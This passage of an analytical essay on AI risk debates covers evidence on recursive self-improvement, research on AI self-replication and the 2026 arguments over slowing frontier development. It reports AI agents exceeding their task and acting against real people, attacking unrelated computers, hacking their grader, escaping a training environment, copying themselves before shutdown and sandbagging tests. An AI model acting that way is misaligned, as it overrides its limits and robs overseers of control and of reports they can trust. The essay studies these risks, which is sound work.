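The other main evidence from 2026 is about the speed of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

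A faster fall in losses might mark the start of an intelligence explosion, but it might also reflect a company's recovery from its mistakes. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, on much larger computers. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the change came at about the same time as a model that OpenAI's president had described as the result of two years' research. Comparable records from other companies would help to test the explanation, because a recovery at OpenAI would not make their losses fall faster too.

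Pretraining loss also reflects only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the same break in trend.

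Neither the 26% nor the sevenfold change shows whether *r* is above 1. The 26% is an estimate of how much research AI does, not of how much further progress that research brings. The sevenfold change is a measure of how fast models improved, whatever the cause. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More money and computers can speed up research without making each improvement any better at producing the next. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also be too slow at first to notice.

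### Routes and obstacles

Self-improvement is only one of the ways AI could go beyond the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, describes four routes to superintelligence. The paper defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Companies could run human-level AI on far more computing power, find a fundamentally new method, combine many AI systems into a group that achieves more than any member could, or let AI recursively improve itself. These routes can operate together, and the other three might still lead to superintelligence if self-improvement stalls.

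Genewein and colleagues also interpret recursive improvement broadly. AI can write better code, design better chips and produce training data for its successors. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, without anyone changing its design. Groups of AI systems might also improve by specialising and using the resources they save to grow.

They list several possible obstacles, including shortages of data, money and energy, and the fact that research tends to get harder. They are fairly optimistic about the last of these. The number of researchers needed to keep improving computer chips took decades to grow 18-fold, but a company could start 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it took computers away from other work. This is a good answer if researchers are what's scarce, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

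Another obstacle is that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. If they are right, AI might have to learn from experiments in the physical world, which would limit its progress to the speed of those experiments.

A more immediate difficulty is that a system can improve itself only if there is some way to determine which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all were about systems that improve against a fixed standard while people check the results. Self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where it can't. This gives some support to the doctoral student's objection about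 judging ideas. But much AI research has a measurable result, such as a lower loss or a faster program, so a system could make a lot of progress before it needed better judgment than people have. The survey also covers only published work, and frontier companies don't publish everything.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how long each doubling of efficiency takes when AI does nearly all the research and the supply of computers stays the same. A company could measure this by reserving a fixed number of chips for experiments and recording how long each new generation of AI takes to halve the computing needed to reach a given test score. Steadily shorter times would mean that *r* is above 1, while longer times would mean that the feedback loop is weakening.

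One or two shorter intervals would not be enough to show that the acceleration will last. Research gets an extra boost while AI is taking over tasks from people, but the boost ends once there are no tasks left to take over. Later, *r* may also fall as the remaining discoveries become harder.

Nobody can run this test yet because people still lead most of the work, but companies could run parts of it now. They could randomly assign teams an older or a newer model, give them similar research problems and equal computing power, and compare their progress. They could also publish better data on efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than all the other inputs to the model combined.

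Companies have commercial reasons to keep such results to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let independent evaluators examine its internal data. One company's data might still not be enough, because in Burtsev's model, companies that learn from each other's improvements can together form a self-amplifying loop even when none of them has one alone.

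## Disagreement over autonomous and self-replicating machines

An AI system that had improved itself could still be running only on one company's computers, where staff could switch it off. If it could also copy itself to other computers, it would be harder to stop. Scientists began working out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself.

### Von Neumann's proof

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in lectures in 1949 that a machine can build another as complicated as itself, even though machine tools are more complicated than the things they make. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after his death, describes a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple parts. The machine has a constructor that can build any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in the right order.

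Suppose someone gives this machine a description of itself. The copier turns the description into three copies. The constructor uses up one copy building a new machine. The controller attaches the second to the new machine, keeps the third, and releases the new machine. Each of the two complete machines can then repeat the process. Von Neumann specified only two copies, which would leave the parent without a description, but his editor noted that a third solves the problem.

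Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses one description of its own design in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that living cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy.

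He also considered what errors would do. A random change to the constructor, copier or controller would usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change to the description would pass to the next machine and, if that machine could still reproduce, to all its descendants.

Von Neumann's proof is about an idealised machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, notes that he left out fuel, energy and self-repair. His one detailed design needed about 200,000 squares on a grid, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. Von Neumann thought it "meaningless" to call a machine reliable or unreliable without specifying its surroundings, and later disputes about self-copying machines have largely been about their surroundings.

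### How copying changes a risk

When a machine copies itself, one failure can multiply. A car with faulty brakes may kill several people, but it doesn't make more cars like itself. How far the failure spreads depends on *m*, the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. After *n* generations, 100 copies become 100 × *m*ⁿ. With an *m* of 1.5, ten generations produce about 5,800 copies. With an *m* of 0.9, only about 35 are left, and they will eventually die out.

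People can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy at once, but they have to keep *m* below 1. They also have less time to learn from a mistake than they would with a machine that stays where it is.

### Joy's essay and the replies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, share the danger that their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that a small group might soon need only knowledge to release an engineered disease or a swarm of tiny machines. He also feared that a laboratory accident could release them.

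The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed protecting the living world with an immune system of tiny machines. Joy thought these machines might themselves attack the living world, so he favoured "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research. He cited as precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons and the international treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. However, the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies with large commercial uses, because inspectors would need access to companies' secrets.

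John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. Their essay, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), accused him of "tunnel vision" for looking at technology and leaving out society. They pointed out that futurists in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulation and treaties had greatly slowed nuclear development. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them. They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

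Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, added that nothing copies itself independently of its surroundings, and that people can change those surroundings. An invasive seaweed, for example, spreads only where conditions suit it and nothing eats it. People have limited diseases by washing their hands and tracking infections, and they can disconnect a computer from a network to protect it from viruses. Such measures lower *m* even if nobody can find every copy. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five.

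Brown and Duguid's point about surroundings is the best answer to Joy, whose comparison between a bomb and a bot doesn't show that *m* would be above 1. But most of their examples are things that can't plan. Seaweed, for instance, can't anticipate divers and move to a safer bay. Brown and Duguid assumed that machines would stay unintelligent for a long time, and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language or common sense. Language models have since made that assumption obsolete. Boycotts also work much better against a food company than against a laboratory working in secret.

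Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, agreed with Joy that self-replicating technologies were dangerous but rejected his remedy of relinquishment. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos also rejected it, but did so because he doubted that faster chips would lead to self-replication.

Drexler had done more than anyone to spread the fear of tiny replicators. In a 1986 book he imagined some that could outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called this scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had concluded that a desktop factory with tiny working parts, no more mobile than a printer, would make things more simply and efficiently than a swarm of replicators would, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway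 replicator requires. Drexler still thought such a replicator was physically possible, but he worried more about what people would deliberately do with nanotechnology.

This is a good argument against an accidental disaster, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to cause one. It also doesn't apply to software, because copying a program takes no difficult engineering and AI companies make money by running many copies of the same model.

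### From robots to software

Software that copies itself is nearly as old as von Neumann's theory. In 1953, on a computer at Princeton, Nils Aall Barricelli ran experiments in which numbers copied themselves, mutated and competed for space. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could multiply out of control. He considered this the lesser danger because it would at worst take down a network, while engineered organisms or tiny machines could do great physical damage.

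That was a reasonable view in 2000, but hospitals, banks and power companies now depend much more on their networks.

An ordinary computer virus follows fixed instructions, so once defenders can recognise it, they can usually block every identical copy. An AI system might try another approach if its first attempt failed. But a virus is small enough to run on almost any computer, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive chips that somebody owns and pays to run. Brown and Duguid's argument is still persuasive here, because owners who notice unauthorised use of their chips can switch them off. It will become less persuasive if capable models can run on cheaper and more common computers.

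### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on a list of "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, among the signatories. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the signatories also presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

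IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This limit covers exact copies and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

Because the rule requires both human approval and human help, a system that can copy itself with approval but without help already violates it. The rule also forbids the ability itself, whether or not the system ever uses it, whereas the line on power-seeking forbids actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence. The other lines forbid substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, and consistently misleading designers or regulators about how likely or able the system is to cross the other lines.

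The signatories wanted developers to prove convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines. One successful copy would show a breach, but no number of failed attempts can show that a system could never copy itself. The rule against copying may also be too broad, because anyone with modest technical skill can download and start an openly published model. It could therefore prohibit almost any competent programming agent built on such a model.

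The clause about new systems also covers self-improvement. When Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model, it did so without further help, but the clause would not apply because the new model was far weaker than the system that trained it. A company whose AI designed an equally capable successor without human help would be in breach even if its managers had approved the project.

### The replication tests

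Nine months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had already crossed such a line. The four computer scientists, from Fudan University in Shanghai, used two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave each one tools for operating a computer and told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate, working copy without human help.

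Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Ten trials each are too few to show that Qwen was better, but they show that both could do it. In a variation, the researchers told the system to have its copy make another copy, and both models managed this at least once.

OpenAI and Google had given their own, more capable models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up to the Fudan study, attributes the difference partly to how the models were tested. Earlier evaluations tested models on separate subtasks, while the Fudan team tested them on the whole task.

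But the Fudan team's whole task was an easy version of self-replication. The system started with its own files and a suitable computer, and had permission to use both. A company's private model would first have to obtain its files, which the company guards, and then find other computers able to run them. Pan and colleagues chose open models partly because a program that relies on a model on OpenAI's servers can't copy that model, and would stop working if OpenAI switched the servers off. Their result shows that a system can copy itself when everything it needs is at hand, but not that it could escape from a company or keep spreading afterwards.

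The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covered more of these difficulties in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in April 2025. The tasks test whether a model can acquire resources, obtain a model's files, start a copy on other computers and keep it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

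UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% in two years. The tasks were simplified, and a 60% success rate on separate tasks could mean a much lower rate for the whole process. If copying took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. A system that could try again would do better, though every failed attempt might alert somebody.

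The scores could also be too low. AISI warns that its methods may underestimate what models can do, and it found that models can sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when told to. It keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how realistic the tasks are. The models of late 2026 are much better at long software projects than those AISI tested in 2025, so their scores would probably be higher. Even a perfect score would leave *m* unknown, because *m* depends on how quickly people find and remove the copies.

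### Ability and inclination

The Fudan trials tested whether the systems could copy themselves, because the researchers told them to. Neither model ever refused, which shows that they followed instructions, not that they would copy themselves unprompted. In the paper's most alarming demonstration, a system copied itself before being shut down, but it was also following an instruction, which the researchers had arranged for the shutdown to trigger. In one failed trial, a system accidentally stopped the program it was running on.

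Someone who wants to release a self-copying AI can tell it to copy itself, so for deliberate misuse, evidence about whether models can do this and will obey matters most. The argument that AI could escape human control also depends on a system copying itself without being asked. In 2025 UK AISI had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to. That is only mildly reassuring, since a model may not attempt something it can't yet do well, and may behave differently when it recognises a test.

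The newest evidence, from 2026, is more about how AI agents are inclined to behave in general than about whether they copy themselves. In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken "sustained action against real people". Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then tightened restrictions on agents' internet access and began monitoring them in real time.

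These incidents show that agents can go well beyond what their operators intended. They are weaker evidence that an agent would copy itself, because an agent may overstep its limits to finish a task without having a goal of staying in operation. But such an agent might also copy itself if that would help it finish the task.

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI had expected. This weakens Brown and Duguid's reassurance in particular, because people can't limit the spread of something they haven't noticed.

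### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The concern is that people will hand over decisions about killing, which is dangerous even if the weapon never copies itself or disobeys anyone. Grey and Segerie therefore class autonomous weapons as misuse, and list autonomous replication separately among the dangerous capabilities of AI.

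In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that such weapons would need no rare materials, so once a major military power began making them, others would produce them cheaply and the weapons would eventually reach terrorists and dictators. Joy had made a similar point about materials, but these weapons would be built in factories rather than replicate themselves.

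Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun both signed the letter, although they disagree about whether superintelligence threatens humanity. Some roboticists defend autonomous weapons, arguing that machines don't panic or take revenge and might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. The letter's signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the side that had the machines, but thought it would also make countries more willing to go to war.

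## Disagreement over slowing down

In January 2015, Russell and LeCun both signed a letter about AI in general that called only for research. The weapons letter that July called for a ban on one use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the January letter, has since collected signatures for much stronger requests. By 2026, employees of the frontier companies were asking for the means to slow AI down.

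### From research to the means of slowing down

The letter of January 2015 called for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", which hardly anyone in the field had reason to oppose. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, part of which it used to fund 37 research projects. In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One principle is that AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself should be under strict controls. Another is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The principles were easy to sign because the strictest ones applied to machines that nobody could yet build.

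The pause letter of March 2023 called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No company stopped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and LeCun and Andrew Ng argued publicly against the pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little, while Gebru and her co-authors objected that it neglected present harms.

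In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which contained no specific requests to companies. They did not sign the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which more than 100,000 people signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

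The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that would have to slow down. Besides Amodei, they include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

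| Date | Request | Some who signed | Some who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2015 | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | Russell, Horvitz, LeCun, Hassabis | – |
| January 2017 | 23 principles, including controls on self-improving AI | Russell, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis | – |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | Bengio, Russell, Musk | Altman, LeCun, Ng, Yudkowsky |
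| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | LeCun, Ng |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| July 2026 | US support for tools to slow automated AI development | Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan | Open only to frontier company staff |

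The July statement is milder than the prohibition proposed nine months earlier because its signatories wanted the option of a slowdown and did not ask for one to begin. But a slowdown would be very hard to carry out without them.

### What a signature shows

A signature shows at most that someone publicly supports a letter, and signatures need checking. Pranksters added false names to the 2023 pause letter, and LeCun had to deny signing it.

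The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. The 1,171 employees would be a large share of the staff who train frontier models but a tiny share of everyone who works for Google and Meta. Unlike professors, employees who sign are criticising their own employer's business. That can be risky, but much less so when the head of the company has also signed, as Amodei did.

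None of these texts bound its signatories to do anything. The July statement calls for government action, and John Schulman added in his comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Gao is right, people can sincerely sign such a statement and still go back to building the next model. A resignation is better evidence of how strongly someone feels, because it means giving up a job.

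### Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

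Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon criticized Anthropic for believing it was the only responsible developer and therefore racing to be first.

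Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger, and Samuel Marks also supported Coxon. Hubinger and Coxon mostly agreed about the risk but reached different conclusions about whether to keep working at Anthropic. Hubinger stayed and wrote that the company was "trying its best".

### The companies call for a slowdown

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. His second was the incident at OpenAI, in which a large group of agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking its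 computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He stressed that training would continue, with enough time to make each model safe.

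Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Altman also responded favourably. President Trump rejected the essay, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's news feature *Pacing the Frontier*. China's foreign ministry also rejected the essay, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that by the end of September Trump and six AI companies had nevertheless signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could help outsiders find out whether a company is being careful, but they don't limit how fast it may develop AI.

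On October 8 Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already left one. The people most likely to take this advice are also the most likely to notice a dangerous model and object to it, so a company that lost them might become less careful. But a company can't build frontier models without skilled staff, and Amodei thinks their choices matter. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, a widespread refusal to work at any frontier company could have a large effect, though a few resignations probably would not.

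### Models that staff did not want to release

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

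OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model keeps criminals from using it but leaves it running on the company's own computers, where it may be helping to build its successor. Withholding it also means only the company benefits from the most capable AI.

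"Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. The two dozen sources are evidence that the debate was happening, but they aren't enough to establish how many people took each side.

### Limits measured by prediction

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a recent proposal by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it exceeded a limit. Constantin (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI wants limits on how much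 smarter than people AI can get* as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

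Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible test, but the UK AI Security Institute reported days later that monitoring was becoming harder. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. They did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

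Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss and offering to work on shared measures. He finds the loss useful for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it is flawed as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

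If the limit were a perplexity of 4, a company could stop pretraining at 4.1 and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning. The finished model might be far more capable than one that had reached 3.9, without crossing the limit. The company could also leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach them later, so that the model did worse on the official measurement. Any common limit would also need a common sample of text. OpenAI's published figures come from predicting its own private code, which it can't give to rivals without letting them train on it.

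Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning seems the most serious of the three. If Christiano is right that such training may teach agents to seek power, limiting only perplexity could steer companies toward the more dangerous method. But Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, and Kaplan wants to fix the measure's faults before anyone relies on it, so they disagree less than the objections suggest.

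### Whether more time would help

The main argument for slowing down is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive anyone well or act coherently by themselves. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

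McCarthy made the same argument in 1973. It is reasonable when applied to laboratory research but much weaker when applied to institutions. Governments could have spent 2023 learning how to inspect data centres and negotiating over what to inspect, neither of which requires a dangerous model. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement saying that the world still lacked such tools.

A badly designed pause could also cause problems later. If companies stopped training for two years while the number of chips doubled every year, they would resume with four times the computing power, and the next model might be a much bigger jump than usual. Slower continuous progress avoids this, as does a pause that also covers chips.

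One argument against slowing down is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's calculations showed that how much delay is worth accepting depends mostly on the size of the risk, but what people give up by waiting also matters. Under most of these proposals, doctors and scientists would keep the AI they already have and wait longer for the next version.

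### China and the problem of going first

Amodei says that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Trump objects to slowing down for almost the same reason. A slowdown by one side could also let the other catch up, which is why the July signatories wanted an international effort.

An example shows how this problem depends on the size of the risk. Suppose two equally advanced countries each value winning the race at 10, an even result at 6, losing at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. If either races, the probability of catastrophe is *p*.

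- If the other country slows down, slowing down too is worth 6, and racing is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). Racing is better when *p* is below 40%.
- If the other country races, slowing down is worth 2 × (1 − *p*), and racing is worth 6 × (1 − *p*). Racing is better whatever *p* is.

If both countries put the risk of catastrophe above 40%, each would keep an agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it. Below 40%, each would want to cheat, and the agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors. The threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe seems compared with losing. If both countries value a catastrophe at −40 instead of 0, racing against a country that slows down is worth 10 − 50*p*, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe, and the threshold falls to 8%. Two governments that privately thought extinction fairly likely might therefore find an agreement easier to keep than their public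 statements suggest, though a government that believes Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" would not find it easier.

The Chinese foreign ministry's reply is weak evidence that China would refuse any agreement. In his essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead dangerous, and he proposes keeping American restrictions on exports to China while asking the Chinese government to cooperate. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see this as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, for example, signed both the Beijing red lines and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

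The same problem exists between American companies, and Anthropic is part of it. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful methods are possible and others copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that rivals then copy the speed as well as the care, which does more harm than good if the care is inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

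### Who decides the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head proposed a slowdown.

The suspicion is fair, though a slowdown would not obviously favour the leading company. A fixed limit on capability would be a sacrifice for the leader because it lets competitors catch up. The larger danger is that a few firms would decide together how fast everyone may go. Competition law exists partly to prevent this, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants would need government support. In November he outlined a law that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent fully recursive self-improvement.

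Government control is also risky, because whoever approves new models decides which ones everyone else may use. Altman and Brockman point out that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. But the current race also concentrates power, because only a few companies can afford to take part.

### The case for a full halt

David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who co-wrote the 2025 interview study of 25 researchers, wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he explains how he and 26 other researchers think governments could enforce one without trusting China. Their plan depends on chips, which every frontier developer needs and which are extremely hard to make.

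Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and replace existing chips with ones that can only run approved models. Anyone who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to train a better model. Companies and hospitals could keep using the AI they have. Krueger's team estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

This answers the objection that a slowdown can't be enforced more practically than the 2023 letter did, but the remaining chips could still matter. If the world had 20 million such chips, 0.1% would be 20,000, roughly as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, and the newer ones are much faster. A hidden project would have to gather them in one place without anyone noticing the electricity they used. But it would benefit from any better training methods researchers discovered in the meantime, perhaps with help from approved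 models. So the plan could probably delay a secret rival for years, though the rival's task would get easier each year. The plan also requires the chipmaking countries to agree at the start, which is the hardest part politically.

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says AI's benefits are too great to give up and that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He also says that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

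### Two disagreements

People can oppose a slowdown for unrelated reasons. LeCun thinks the danger is negligible, so he would see little point in a slowdown even if every country obeyed it. The security specialist John Strand told TechRadar that limits adopted by single companies or countries would be hard to maintain while the United States and China had strong incentives to continue. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race and did not say the danger was small. An experiment showing that models seek power might change LeCun's mind, but it would give Strand no reason to think China would comply. A reliable way to detect secret training might change Strand's mind, but it would give LeCun no reason to think AI is dangerous.

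Amodei and Krueger both think AI could be catastrophic and disagree mainly about what can be done. Krueger thinks governments can stop its development. Amodei thinks they can't, but that companies can make AI safe if they have more time. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence counts against Amodei's view that companies can make AI safe, and nobody has yet tried Krueger's chip proposal.

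The 2023 ESPAI question about the pace of progress comes closest to separating the two disagreements among researchers in general, because it did not mention China, cheating or enforcement. Respondents still split almost evenly between slower and faster progress, so many of them objected to slowing down for reasons other than cheating by rivals. They answered three years before AI agents broke out of their tests and Coxon resigned.
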